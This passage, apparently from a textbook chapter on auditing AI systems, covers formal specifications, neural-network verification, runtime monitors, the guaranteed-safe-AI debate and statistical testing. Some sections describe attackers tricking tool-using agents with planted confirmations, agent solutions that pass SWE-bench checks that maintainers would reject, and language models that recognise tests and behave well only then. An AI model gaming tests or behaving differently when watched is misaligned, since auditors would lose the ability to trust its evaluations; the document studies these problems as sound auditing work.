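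Logic can also be combined with a grader. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) splits a company's policy on confidentiality agreements into logical rules and small factual questions. A language model answers the questions from the text of a contract, and ordinary software applies the rules to the answers. An auditor can check each answer separately, which is much easier than disputing an overall verdict.

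### Machine translation into logic

Most people who know what a system should do can't write temporal logic, so researchers have trained models to translate for them. Accuracy depends heavily on the kind of rule. Ye and colleagues tested signal temporal logic (STL) rules with physical units and time limits, and had people check 100 translations in each of two languages. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler logic whose basic statements are either true or false, and used software to check whether each translation was logically equivalent to the correct one. The table's last column gives results for each team's own small model.

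| Test | Large general models | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| STL rules in English (Ye and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7: 53% | 53% |
| Instructions to a robot about places and objects (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5: 91.0%; GPT-6 Astra: 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested rules of a shape absent from the training data (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5: 74.0%; GPT-6 Astra: 73.3% | 66.3% |
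| Commands to a mine rover (Schön and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5: 97.2%; GPT-6 Astra: 96.2% | 95.4% |

The models in the lower rows are newer, but the tests are different, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from better models. Schön and colleagues also ran each of the large models only once. Even at the best figure, about one rule in 36 is translated wrongly, and for nested rules it is about one in four. A wrong formula can still be well formed, so the user may get no warning. Someone therefore has to check any machine translation of a safety rule.

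### Correct formulas, wrong rules

The simplest way a precise specification can fail to protect people is by omitting a harm. For example, a hiring program might receive equal numbers of applications from younger men, older men, younger women and older women, and pass 30% of the younger men, 70% of the older men, 70% of the younger women and 30% of the older women. The pass rate is 50% for men, women, younger people and older people, so the gap is zero under both a rule about sex and a rule about age, even though older women pass at less than half the rate of older men.

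Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) give an example with real software in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*. They work at Sondera, which develops controls for AI agents, and they tested their own method. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records, turned 23 of the rules into code by hand, and reported that the guarded agent committed no violations, but that result covers only the 23 rules. When Mondl and colleagues used language models to translate more of the policy into code and replayed the same 300 runs, their rules would have blocked 167 of them.

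A specification can also refer to something that no sensor or record measures. The braking formula uses the gap, but the software has only a sensor's estimate of it, and that estimate was the problem in the car that missed pedestrians at night. The hiring example used the number of qualified applicants, which no employer knows, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. If the employer uses old performance ratings instead, and past managers underrated women, the rule will also be biased against women.

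Machine translators have the same difficulty. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that existing systems translate the logic of a sentence accurately but struggle to connect its terms to the states of a particular system. For example, a user may ask a robot to take a bookbag to shipping when the robot's software knows only "backpack" and "loading dock". *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that chooses from a list of the system's own terms, so it can't help when the right term isn't on the list. It got 95.5% of complete translations right, 1.4 times the best earlier result.

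The source of a fact also matters. If a rule requires the customer's confirmation, an attacker can plant a false confirmation in text the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues' guard therefore accepts confirmations only from a separate screen that the agent can't write to.

Finally, a system can meet a rule in a way nobody wanted. The braking formula requires the brakes to be on at some moment in every second, so a car that taps them briefly once a second complies all the way into the lorry ahead. A better version uses the operator U, for "until":

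G ( gap < 10 → F[0,1] ( brake U ( gap ≥ 10 or speed = 0 ) ) )

Now the brakes must stay on until the gap has reopened or the car has stopped. The four-fifths rule has a similar loophole. An employer that passes 30% of women and 45% of men can comply by cutting the men's rate to 37%, which raises the ratio to 0.81 without passing any more women.

A system that does nothing satisfies every prohibition. In a second experiment, Sankar and colleagues tested agents against people who tried to trick them into harmful actions. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success at ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had permission only to read records, so they couldn't finish any task that involved changing one. In the medical experiment, 86 of the 300 runs included an attempt to change a record, and the new rules would have blocked 85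 of them. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent under these rules could still do its job. Engineers distinguish safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually does), and a specification for a useful system needs both. The car's specification would need a rule that it reaches its destination as well as a rule against collisions.

### Who writes the specification and who checks it

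*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) assigns the writing of formal specifications for safety-critical systems to designers and domain experts. That is sensible for stopping distances, where the experts mostly agree on the aim. It works less well for hiring, where the choice between equal pass rates and equal error rates affects who gets a job. A legislature or regulator should probably make that choice, after hearing from applicants as well as employers, and leave the formula to specialists. Developers have an interest in rules that their products already meet, but they know what their sensors and records contain, so they have to help write the detailed version. The auditor shouldn't write the rule, because they would later be judging their own work. ForHumanity keeps auditors and advisers apart for the same reason.

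The auditor can validate the specification. A sensible start is to match each listed hazard to the rule that deals with it, which exposes any hazards the rules omit. The auditor then checks which sensor or record supplies each term in a rule and how large the errors are.

The next check is whether a system that meets the specification would also meet the requirement behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this verifying intent, and treat it as separate from checking that the software meets the specification. The braking rule fails this check at 50 km/h. A car at that speed travels almost 14 m in one second, so it could hit a stationary obstacle 10 m ahead before the rule requires it to brake. Using the stopping-distance formula from the first section with a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a 10 m threshold is enough only up to about 25 km/h. At 50 km/h the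 threshold would need to be about 26 m.

A line of arithmetic reveals that mistake, but others are harder to spot, and reading the formula carefully is a poor way to find them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of STL rules for a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People did worst on the cases that matter most to an auditor, where a plan could obey the rules and still lose. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Rewriting the formula as indented English or a decision tree made no significant difference.

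A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also called *STL*, found 65% accuracy, which neither active-learning exercises nor feedback significantly improved. Both experiments used a game, and a professional auditor would have more time and more at stake. Even so, an auditor's signed statement that they have read a specification and found it adequate is weak evidence that it is.

People may do better when they judge examples. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that compares candidate formulas, finds a run on which two of them disagree, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next, but one candidate formula requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. The program shows the user a run with two pickups and one delivery,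 and the user's rejection eliminates that formula. In tests on 36 target formulas, the program found the right one every time when it compared all the candidates, asking about six questions on average after the first ten labelled runs. But the "user" was a simulation that always answered correctly, and real people would make mistakes.

Experts benefit from examples too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) expresses dangerous driving situations from an international standard in STL. The team used a tool that generates example runs for a formula, and found it helpful despite their own background in logic. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) tests a similar aid for the rules that control who may use a company's cloud systems. The software summarises in readable form which requests a policy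 allows. With these summaries, reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task rose from 39% to 93%. Siu and colleagues saw a much smaller effect from rewording the rules, perhaps because the summaries describe what the rules let through.

An auditor of the braking car could use this approach without special software. They could collect recordings of past crashes and near misses, add some invented runs such as the one with the tapping brakes, and check them all against the specification. If a run that ended in a crash passes, either the specification has a loophole or it omits something the system needed to do. The collection should also include ordinary drives, because if a rule fails most of them, someone will soon switch it off.

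## Proving that a system meets its specification

Checking recorded drives against a specification shows only whether those drives complied. A proof covers every case the specification describes, including cases nobody has tried. Engineers have proved properties of ordinary software for decades, and the explicit steps that programmers write make this easier. Proving properties of neural networks is harder because their parameters are thousands or billions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can say what each one is for.

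### A proof for a network with two units

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a given region. The user specifies the region and the property. The verifier then looks for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output lacks the property. If it finds one, the network does not meet the specification. If it can rule out every counterexample, it has proved the property. Sometimes it runs out of time before it can do either.

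Here is a network small enough to check by hand, with inputs x1 and x2, units h1 and h2, and output y:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 + h2

Each unit works out a total and passes it on if it is positive; otherwise it passes on zero. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the specification requires that the output y never exceed 1.5. At the four corners of this region y is either 0 or 1, so a tester who tried only the corners would find nothing wrong, but would leave infinitely many other inputs untested.

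The quickest approach is to work out the range of each unit separately. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y can't exceed 2. This doesn't show whether the network meets the specification, because 2 is over the limit but the network may never reach it. The bound is loose because h1 reaches 1 only when x2 is 0 and h2 reaches 1 only when x2 is 1, so they can't both reach 1 at once.

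The verifier can get a better answer by splitting the region according to which units are active, meaning they output a positive number.

| Active units | Formula for y | Highest possible y |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2·x1 − 1 | 1 |
| Only h1 | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| Only h2 | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds. If the specification had required y to stay below 0.9, the same table would have led to a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.

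The trouble is that each extra unit can double the number of cases. Two units give four, and 300 units give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting by using better bounds. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, which is a straight line. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x1 + x2)/2 = x1 + 1/2 ≤ 1.5

because x2 cancels out. That proves the original property without any splitting. It wouldn't be enough to prove that y stays below 1.2, so for that the verifier would have to split the region and calculate new bounds for each part. This combination of straight-line bounds and selective splitting is how the best current verifiers work.

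### Aircraft advisories and image classifiers

The classic test for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 neural networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. Each network has 300 units in six layers, takes five numbers that describe the situation, and gives a score to each of five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A property might require that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and slower.

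The standard set of ten properties dates from 2017. Researchers now check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 checks. At first a check took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three verifiers have now settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific situation in which a network breaks its rule, which an auditor can put in a report.

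Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. These success rates are a poor guide to networks in general, because the people who proposed the checks often picked ones that were hard but potentially solvable. The results for individual groups of networks are more informative.

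| Networks | Parameters per network | What may vary | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 numbers describing the two aircraft | 186 of 186 settled (139 proofs, 47 counterexamples) |
| Image generator joined to a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 numbers that control the image | 20 of 21 (8 proofs, 12 counterexamples) |
| Classifiers for small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 pixel values, each by a little | 160 of 200 (127 proofs, 33 counterexamples) |
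| Classifiers chosen because they are hard to verify | – | All pixel values, each by a little | 38 of 60 (27 proofs, 11 counterexamples) |

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. But some of its checks let only a single pixel change, so most of the units stay either active or inactive throughout and need no splitting. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only about 70,000 parameters, and their makers had to reduce the number of layers to make verification feasible. The parameter count of the largest verified network is therefore a poor guide to what auditors could verify in practice.

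Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but the stronger the guarantee they want, the less accurate the network tends to be. One of the classifiers in the competition was trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel. It labelled 84% of test pictures correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that no such change could affect the answer for 66% of them. For a similar network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

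Even a proof of this kind covers only small changes to particular pictures. A car maker could prove that slight noise never makes the system mistake a correctly recognised pedestrian for a plastic bag, and the car could still miss someone in a dark coat, because the image of that person isn't a slightly noisy version of any picture in the test set. The image generator in the table tries to get round this by drawing road scenes with a vehicle at a given distance. The verifier then checks that the estimated distance is about right for a range of scenes, but the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw.

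### Errors in the verifier itself

Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the program that finished fourth gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can expose a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. Researchers have therefore built test networks with known answers, some with counterexamples designed to be hard to find.

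Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round every result, and different software may round differently. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic can fail on the actual machine. To deal with this, the organisers checked every counterexample in one fixed software environment, which makes the results repeatable but doesn't show which answer is right in borderline cases.

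An auditor can allow a margin, because rounding is very unlikely to push an output from 1 to above 1.5, and can also run a second verifier that works differently. A verifier that outputs its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check would be better still, and Ladner and colleagues hope to require this in future competitions. All of these checks need the network's weights, so the auditor must have white-box access unless the company can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a calculation came out as claimed without revealing the data behind it.

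### Checking a controller together with its physics

The ACAS Xu properties concern the network's advice, and good advice doesn't guarantee that two aircraft will miss each other. To prove that they will, engineers have to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft move.

Reachability analysis can prove that a system controlled by a neural network will avoid dangerous states for a given period. It starts with a set of states in which the system might begin, such as a range of positions and speeds. The verifier calculates every action the network could output from those states, then every state the system could reach before the network acts again, and repeats this step by step. The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to calculate, so the verifier uses a simpler shape that is certain to contain it. If the shape never touches a dangerous state, the system is safe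 for that period. If it does, the system might still be safe, because the shape includes states that the system can't reach.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for proving that a system meets its specification. One test is an adaptive cruise control, a neural network with five layers of 20 units that adjusts a car's speed ten times a second. The car is travelling at about 30 m/s, roughly 80 to 100 m behind another car, when the driver ahead brakes gently. The specification requires the gap to stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. A tool called CORA proved in about three seconds of computing that the system meets this requirement for the next five seconds.

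The proof covers every starting position and speed in the given ranges, which no number of test drives could do. But the ranges are narrow: the following car's starting speed, for example, can vary by only 0.2 m/s. The car ahead is still travelling at more than 20 m/s at the end of the five seconds, so the proof doesn't cover braking to a halt. A manufacturer would need many such proofs to cover normal driving.

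The method can fail on longer or more complicated tasks. In a spacecraft docking test, simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated set of possible states grew so much over 40 seconds that CORA's result was inconclusive. For a cart that balances a pole, verification succeeded only after the team cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states. Training can also make verification much faster. CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary navigation controller for a small robot, but only about 2 seconds for one trained to cope with uncertainty.

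A test called VerticalCAS shows how much a proof can depend on its assumptions. Its networks tell a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. When the advice is to climb, the model lets the pilot accelerate upward at between a quarter and a third of gravity. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second towards another about 130 feet below, CORA proved that the two stay at least 100 feet apart if the pilot always picks the middle of that range. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, the aircraft come closer than that. The networks are the same in both cases, so an auditor who read only that the controller had passed would not know that the result depends on how the pilot is assumed to respond.

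### A monitor and a simple fallback

Engineers can sometimes avoid verifying the network by using runtime assurance. The network controls the system, but a small monitor switches control to a simpler, well-understood fallback controller when necessary. Only the monitor and the fallback controller need a proof.

For example, a car controlled by a neural network might be heading for a stationary obstacle at 50 km/h. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates whether the car could still stop if the network accelerated as hard as possible until the next check. If the car's maximum acceleration is 3 metres per second squared, it would cover 1.4 m in that tenth of a second and reach about 51 km/h. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the formula from the first section gives a stopping distance of 16.8 m from that speed. The monitor therefore lets the network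 continue only if the gap is at least 18.2 m, and otherwise applies full braking.

The proof is short. Whenever a check succeeds, the car will still be able to stop at the time of the next check, whatever the network does in between. If the next check succeeds, the same reasoning applies again. If it fails, the fallback controller stops the car in time. The proof holds for a network of any size, however badly it behaves.

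Like the stopping-distance proof in the first section, this one depends on the sensors and the road. The fallback also has to be safe in the circumstances. Full braking on a busy motorway may cause a rear-end collision, and an aircraft can't simply stop. A cautious monitor will also sometimes take over when there is no real danger.

The guard for tool calls described in the previous section applies a similar idea to language models. Its fallback is to refuse the call, which is easy to implement but can leave the customer without help.

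### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this kind of reasoning to AI systems much more capable than cruise control. Their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, combines a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For the braking car, the world model would include the stopping-distance formula and the assumptions about the road, and the specification would forbid collisions. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

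Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for proof in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that even an AI system far more intelligent than any human can't prove something false or do something provably impossible. Proofs can be extremely hard to find, but they are easy to check. A 300-line program can check proofs in all of mainstream mathematics. People could therefore let an AI system they don't trust search for a proof, then check the proof with a small program they do trust, without needing to know whether the system's goals were good.

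In one proposal, a person with AI assistance writes the specification, and an AI system produces both the software and a proof that it complies. Computer chips would not run software without a valid proof. The same principle would apply to other dangerous equipment. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, the design program, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones meant to spread the virus would each need a proof of safety to operate.

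Tegmark and Omohundro expect the software in this plan to be mostly ordinary code rather than neural networks, because they think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify. AI systems would write the code, or researchers would extract what a network has learned and turn it into code. They point to seL4, the core of an operating system, as evidence that people can build substantial software with a full proof, though they add that it took a "gargantuan effort". They expect AI to greatly reduce that effort. Vibecheck's second place is modest evidence in their favour, since it shows that AI can already help a small team build a competitive verifier in two months, although writing a verifier doesn't require anyone to define safety.

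### Does the difficulty just move?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, gives the main objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants formal methods to be among the approaches to AI safety, but he thinks some of their supporters promise far too much. He argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is much too large for verifiers, and that proofs that ignore rounding are irrelevant to real models. The 2026 competition supports his point about size, since nothing in it comes close to a proof about a model that large. His point about rounding is too strong for small networks, where a large margin can allow for rounding errors and at least one verifier, PyRAT, accounts for them.

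His more fundamental objection is that a proof moves the problem into the world model. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and he would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless to humans would require a model of human biology that nobody has, and he estimates that building one would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

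If the specification says that the system must be harmless, somebody has to define "harmless". Even a correct proof about a design doesn't establish that the physical machine was built to that design, has no faulty parts and contains no backdoor. Checking that would take physical inspections, which might have to continue for as long as the machine is in use.

Supporters of the approach reply that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, as they already do with computer chips, instead of having to prove things about whatever system they are given. A large neural network can stay messy as long as a gatekeeper checks a proof before any of its proposals take effect. In the DNA example, the machine would only have to keep to a list of sequences that a biosafety board had approved, and wouldn't have to predict what a sequence does in the human body.

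This is a good answer to the complaint about large networks because, like the braking monitor, it requires no knowledge of the network. The approved list also makes the DNA problem manageable, but only by setting a much weaker requirement. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of designs "provably safe for humans", while a list guarantees only that nobody bypasses the board. The board still has to judge each sequence, and it may not notice that a customer could join several approved fragments into something dangerous. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before making anything new, including a vaccine.

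Supporters also argue that a system without a proof of safety probably has weaknesses, and that a sufficiently capable AI system will find and exploit them. If that is right, proofs may be necessary, but they may still be impossible for the dangers people worry about most. The critics' strongest arguments are about whether such proofs are possible.

Another disagreement is about whether systems with proofs could compete. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and so expects companies to keep using neural networks for them. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that learned systems outperform anything people know how to code in areas such as translation. Their plan therefore depends on turning what those systems have learned into code without losing too much of it, and it isn't clear that this can be done for a large language model.

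### Where proof is worth the effort

The objection about world models is important for cyberphysical systems, but engineers can often address it. They have good models of braking, can measure how slippery a road is or how late a sensor reacts, and can add a margin for what they don't know. It is therefore sensible to require proof for a controller with a narrow task. A monitor with a simple fallback is usually more worthwhile than trying to verify a large network. Perception remains the weak point because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

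Less can be proved about the hiring program, and how much depends heavily on how the rule is worded. For the rule about applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, a verifier can run two copies of a small network side by side and look for a pair of applications that get different results. The competition's earlier specification format couldn't express a rule about two runs of the same network, but the 2026 version can. A verifier could also prove that an extra year of relevant experience never lowers an applicant's score. Such proofs would cover every possible application within the stated ranges, while an auditor submitting matched pairs could test only some of them.

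Whether a system keeps the gap between men's and women's pass rates within a limit depends on who applies. Auditors can calculate the gap for last year's applicants, but to prove that the system will stay within the limit for next year's, they would have to assume what those applicants will be like.

Systems that handle free text are even harder to verify. One set of checks in the 2026 competition covers text classifiers for chatbots, including one meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a human. The researchers generate variations of a sentence with the same meaning, use a language model to turn each one into a point defined by 30 numbers, and draw a box around the points. The verifier then tries to prove that a small network of about 4,000 parameters classifies every point in the box correctly. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers,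 and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box.

For a chatbot that gives medical advice, the world model would have to include the patient, what they do with the answer, and much of medicine. No one is close to having such a model. The ordinary software around the chatbot is a much better target for proof. A company could try to prove that nobody can reach patients' records without valid credentials, or that the chatbot can't change a prescription unless a doctor has approved it. An auditor could check such a proof without judging the chatbot's advice, but somebody would still have to test it.

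## Testing a specification: what a number of trials can show

Auditors have to test behaviour that nobody can prove correct, such as how a chatbot gives medical advice or how a car recognises pedestrians. With enough trials, they can estimate an upper limit on how often the system fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose auditors put an obstacle in front of the braking car 300 times, in conditions picked at random from ordinary driving, and it stops every time. If the car fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent of each other, the chance of n successes in a row is

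(1 − p)ⁿ

If a car fails in 1% of trials, the chance that it completes 300 independent trials without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 trials would very probably have exposed such a car.

To get a general rule, the auditors look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

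p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a system that doesn't fail in n independent trials has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. It takes 300 trials without a failure to show a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%. The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the system's failure rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what the auditors knew about the system beforehand.

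The rule applies only if there are no failures. If the car fails once, the auditors need 473 trials in total to show a rate under 1%. If the manufacturer repairs the fault, the car is a new system and the auditors should start counting again.

Testers also have to report every attempt. A car that fails 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so a manufacturer who runs the whole test 14 times without disclosing the failures has roughly even odds of getting a clean result to publish.

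### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied the exact version of this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND. The number of failure-free miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence level and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. With C at 95%, this is the rule of three again. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. Injuries and crashes are more common, so they need far fewer miles.

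| Human rate to match, per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | About 2 months |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | About 4 weeks |

Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a death. By the rule of three, that mileage was only enough to show that their death rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, which is more than 200 times the human rate. The cars may have been much safer than that.

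The required distance also depends on the chosen confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass half the time.

Real fleets will have fatal crashes, and to estimate the rate within 20%, auditors would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Safer cars take even longer to measure because they have fewer crashes. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone before they put the cars on sale. Robotaxi fleets are now much larger than Google's was, but the miles they drive with passengers come after release.

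### How many applicants a fairness test needs

The hiring program produces plenty of rejections to count, but the auditors have to estimate a difference between two groups, which also takes a lot of data. Suppose they test it on 100 women and 100 men, and it passes 30% of the women and 45% of the men. With n people in each group, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about

1.96 × √( [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55] / n )

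For n = 100 this is 0.13, so the gap is 15 percentage points, plus or minus 13. The auditors can be fairly sure that the program favours men, but the true gap could be anywhere from 2 to 28 points. They can't tell whether it exceeds the employer's limit of 5 points. The impact ratio of 0.67 has a range of about 0.46 to 0.96, so they can't tell whether the program breaks the four-fifths rule either.

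The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many applicants. To get it down to 3 points, the auditors need about 1,950 applicants per group. They would need roughly that precision for the program in the earlier audit, because its gap of 8 points was only 3 points above the limit.

Many employers never get that many applicants for one type of job. Their auditors can run CVs from elsewhere through the program, but the people described in them may differ from the employer's own applicants. Or they can limit the conclusion to last year's applicants, in which case the gap they measure has no margin of error if they have all the results.

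Matched pairs need fewer trials because they test a stricter requirement, which a single pair with different results violates. If 300 randomly chosen pairs all get equal results, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the share of pairs that violate the requirement.

Auditors can also find gaps that don't exist. If they compare 20 pairs of groups and the program treats all of them alike, there is about a 64% chance that at least one gap will look significant at the 95% level, assuming the comparisons are independent. This is another reason to write down the comparisons before looking at the results.

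### Faster ways to find rare failures

Random trials waste most of their effort on easy cases. In simulation, auditors can search for the hard ones.

Falsification uses the robustness score, which measures how far a run is from breaking a rule. A search program runs the simulation, changes the conditions slightly, and keeps the changes that lower the score. If the score falls below zero, the program has found a failure.

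The braking car from the safety case detects obstacles at 60 m and travels at 50 km/h. It stops with 44 m to spare on a dry road, but only about 8 m on a slippery one. A pass-or-fail test would record two passes, but because the score falls, the search tries even slipperier roads and finds the crash on ice.

The search can get stuck where every small change raises the score, even though a very different situation would cause a crash. If the search finds no crash, the rule of three can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the trials weren't picked at random from ordinary driving. The search may also find a crash so unlikely that no manufacturer would worry about it, such as one where three other drivers make absurd mistakes in the same second.

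Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failures. At each moment of the simulation, a learning program sets what goes wrong, such as how noisy the sensor is or whether a pedestrian steps out. It earns a reward for causing a crash and loses points for unlikely events, so over many runs it learns to cause crashes with fairly ordinary events. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method and used it to test a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions.

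Importance sampling measures how often failures happen, which neither of the previous two methods does. The auditors make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than in reality, then correct for this when they calculate the failure rate. Suppose one drive in 1,000 is on ice, and the car crashes on 10% of icy drives and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 10,000 drives, so 1,000 ordinary drives would probably contain none. If the auditors make half the drives icy, 1,000 drives will contain about 50 crashes. Icy drives are now 500 times too common, so the auditors count each crash as 1/500 of a crash. That gives 0.1 crashes per 1,000 drives, which equals the true rate of one in 10,000.

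These methods can greatly reduce the amount of driving a test needs. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios*, Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) simulated human drivers cutting in front of an automated car and made risky cut-ins more common. They estimated that 1,000 simulated miles exposed the car to as many challenging situations as 2 to 20 million miles on real roads. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined importance sampling with simulated drivers that had learned when to make a dangerous move. They tested a real car on a track among these simulated vehicles and reported that the evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

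These results depend on knowing how common each danger is. If one drive in 100 is actually on ice, the estimate in the example is ten times too low. An auditor also cannot make a danger more common in the simulator if nobody thought to include it. For example, a car that fails to detect pedestrians in dark coats will do well in a simulator where everyone wears bright ones.

### Tests that differ from real use

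All these calculations assume that the test resembles real use. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but points out that the inference assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes.

The trials also have to be independent. If the auditors test the car ten times a day for 30 days, and each day's weather and light largely decide the results, they have something closer to 30 trials than 300. The rule of three then gives a limit of 10% instead of 1%. Asking a chatbot the same medical question in 300 slightly different ways creates a similar problem.

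Even a large and varied test can measure the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified tests AI agents on real programming problems and accepts a solution if it passes a set of automatic checks. METR's *Notes* report a study from March 2026 in which the software's maintainers examined solutions that had passed and would have rejected about half of them. More trials of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often the agents pass the checks.

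Systems and their surroundings also change after the test. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft standard that went back to its committee for more work, gives the example of self-driving cars. Developers tested them among human drivers, but as more cars on the road become self-driving, testers may no longer know what the right behaviour is. The draft recommends continuous testing.

Updates are a more direct problem. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If the manufacturer changes the driving software every month, no version gets close to 275 million miles. The manufacturer can argue that most of the old evidence still applies because the change was small, but then the safety claim depends on that argument as well as the mileage. For the hiring program, rerunning the whole test after each update is usually easier.

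### Models that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. A simple hiring program can't do this by itself, since it calculates a score from whatever application it receives. But a language model can recognise a test from clues in the text, which is called evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of an auditor's tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 300 tests, only about 60 of them are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on its failure rate instead of 1%. In practice the auditor doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognises, and if it recognises all of them, the 300 passes provide no evidence of its ordinary behaviour.

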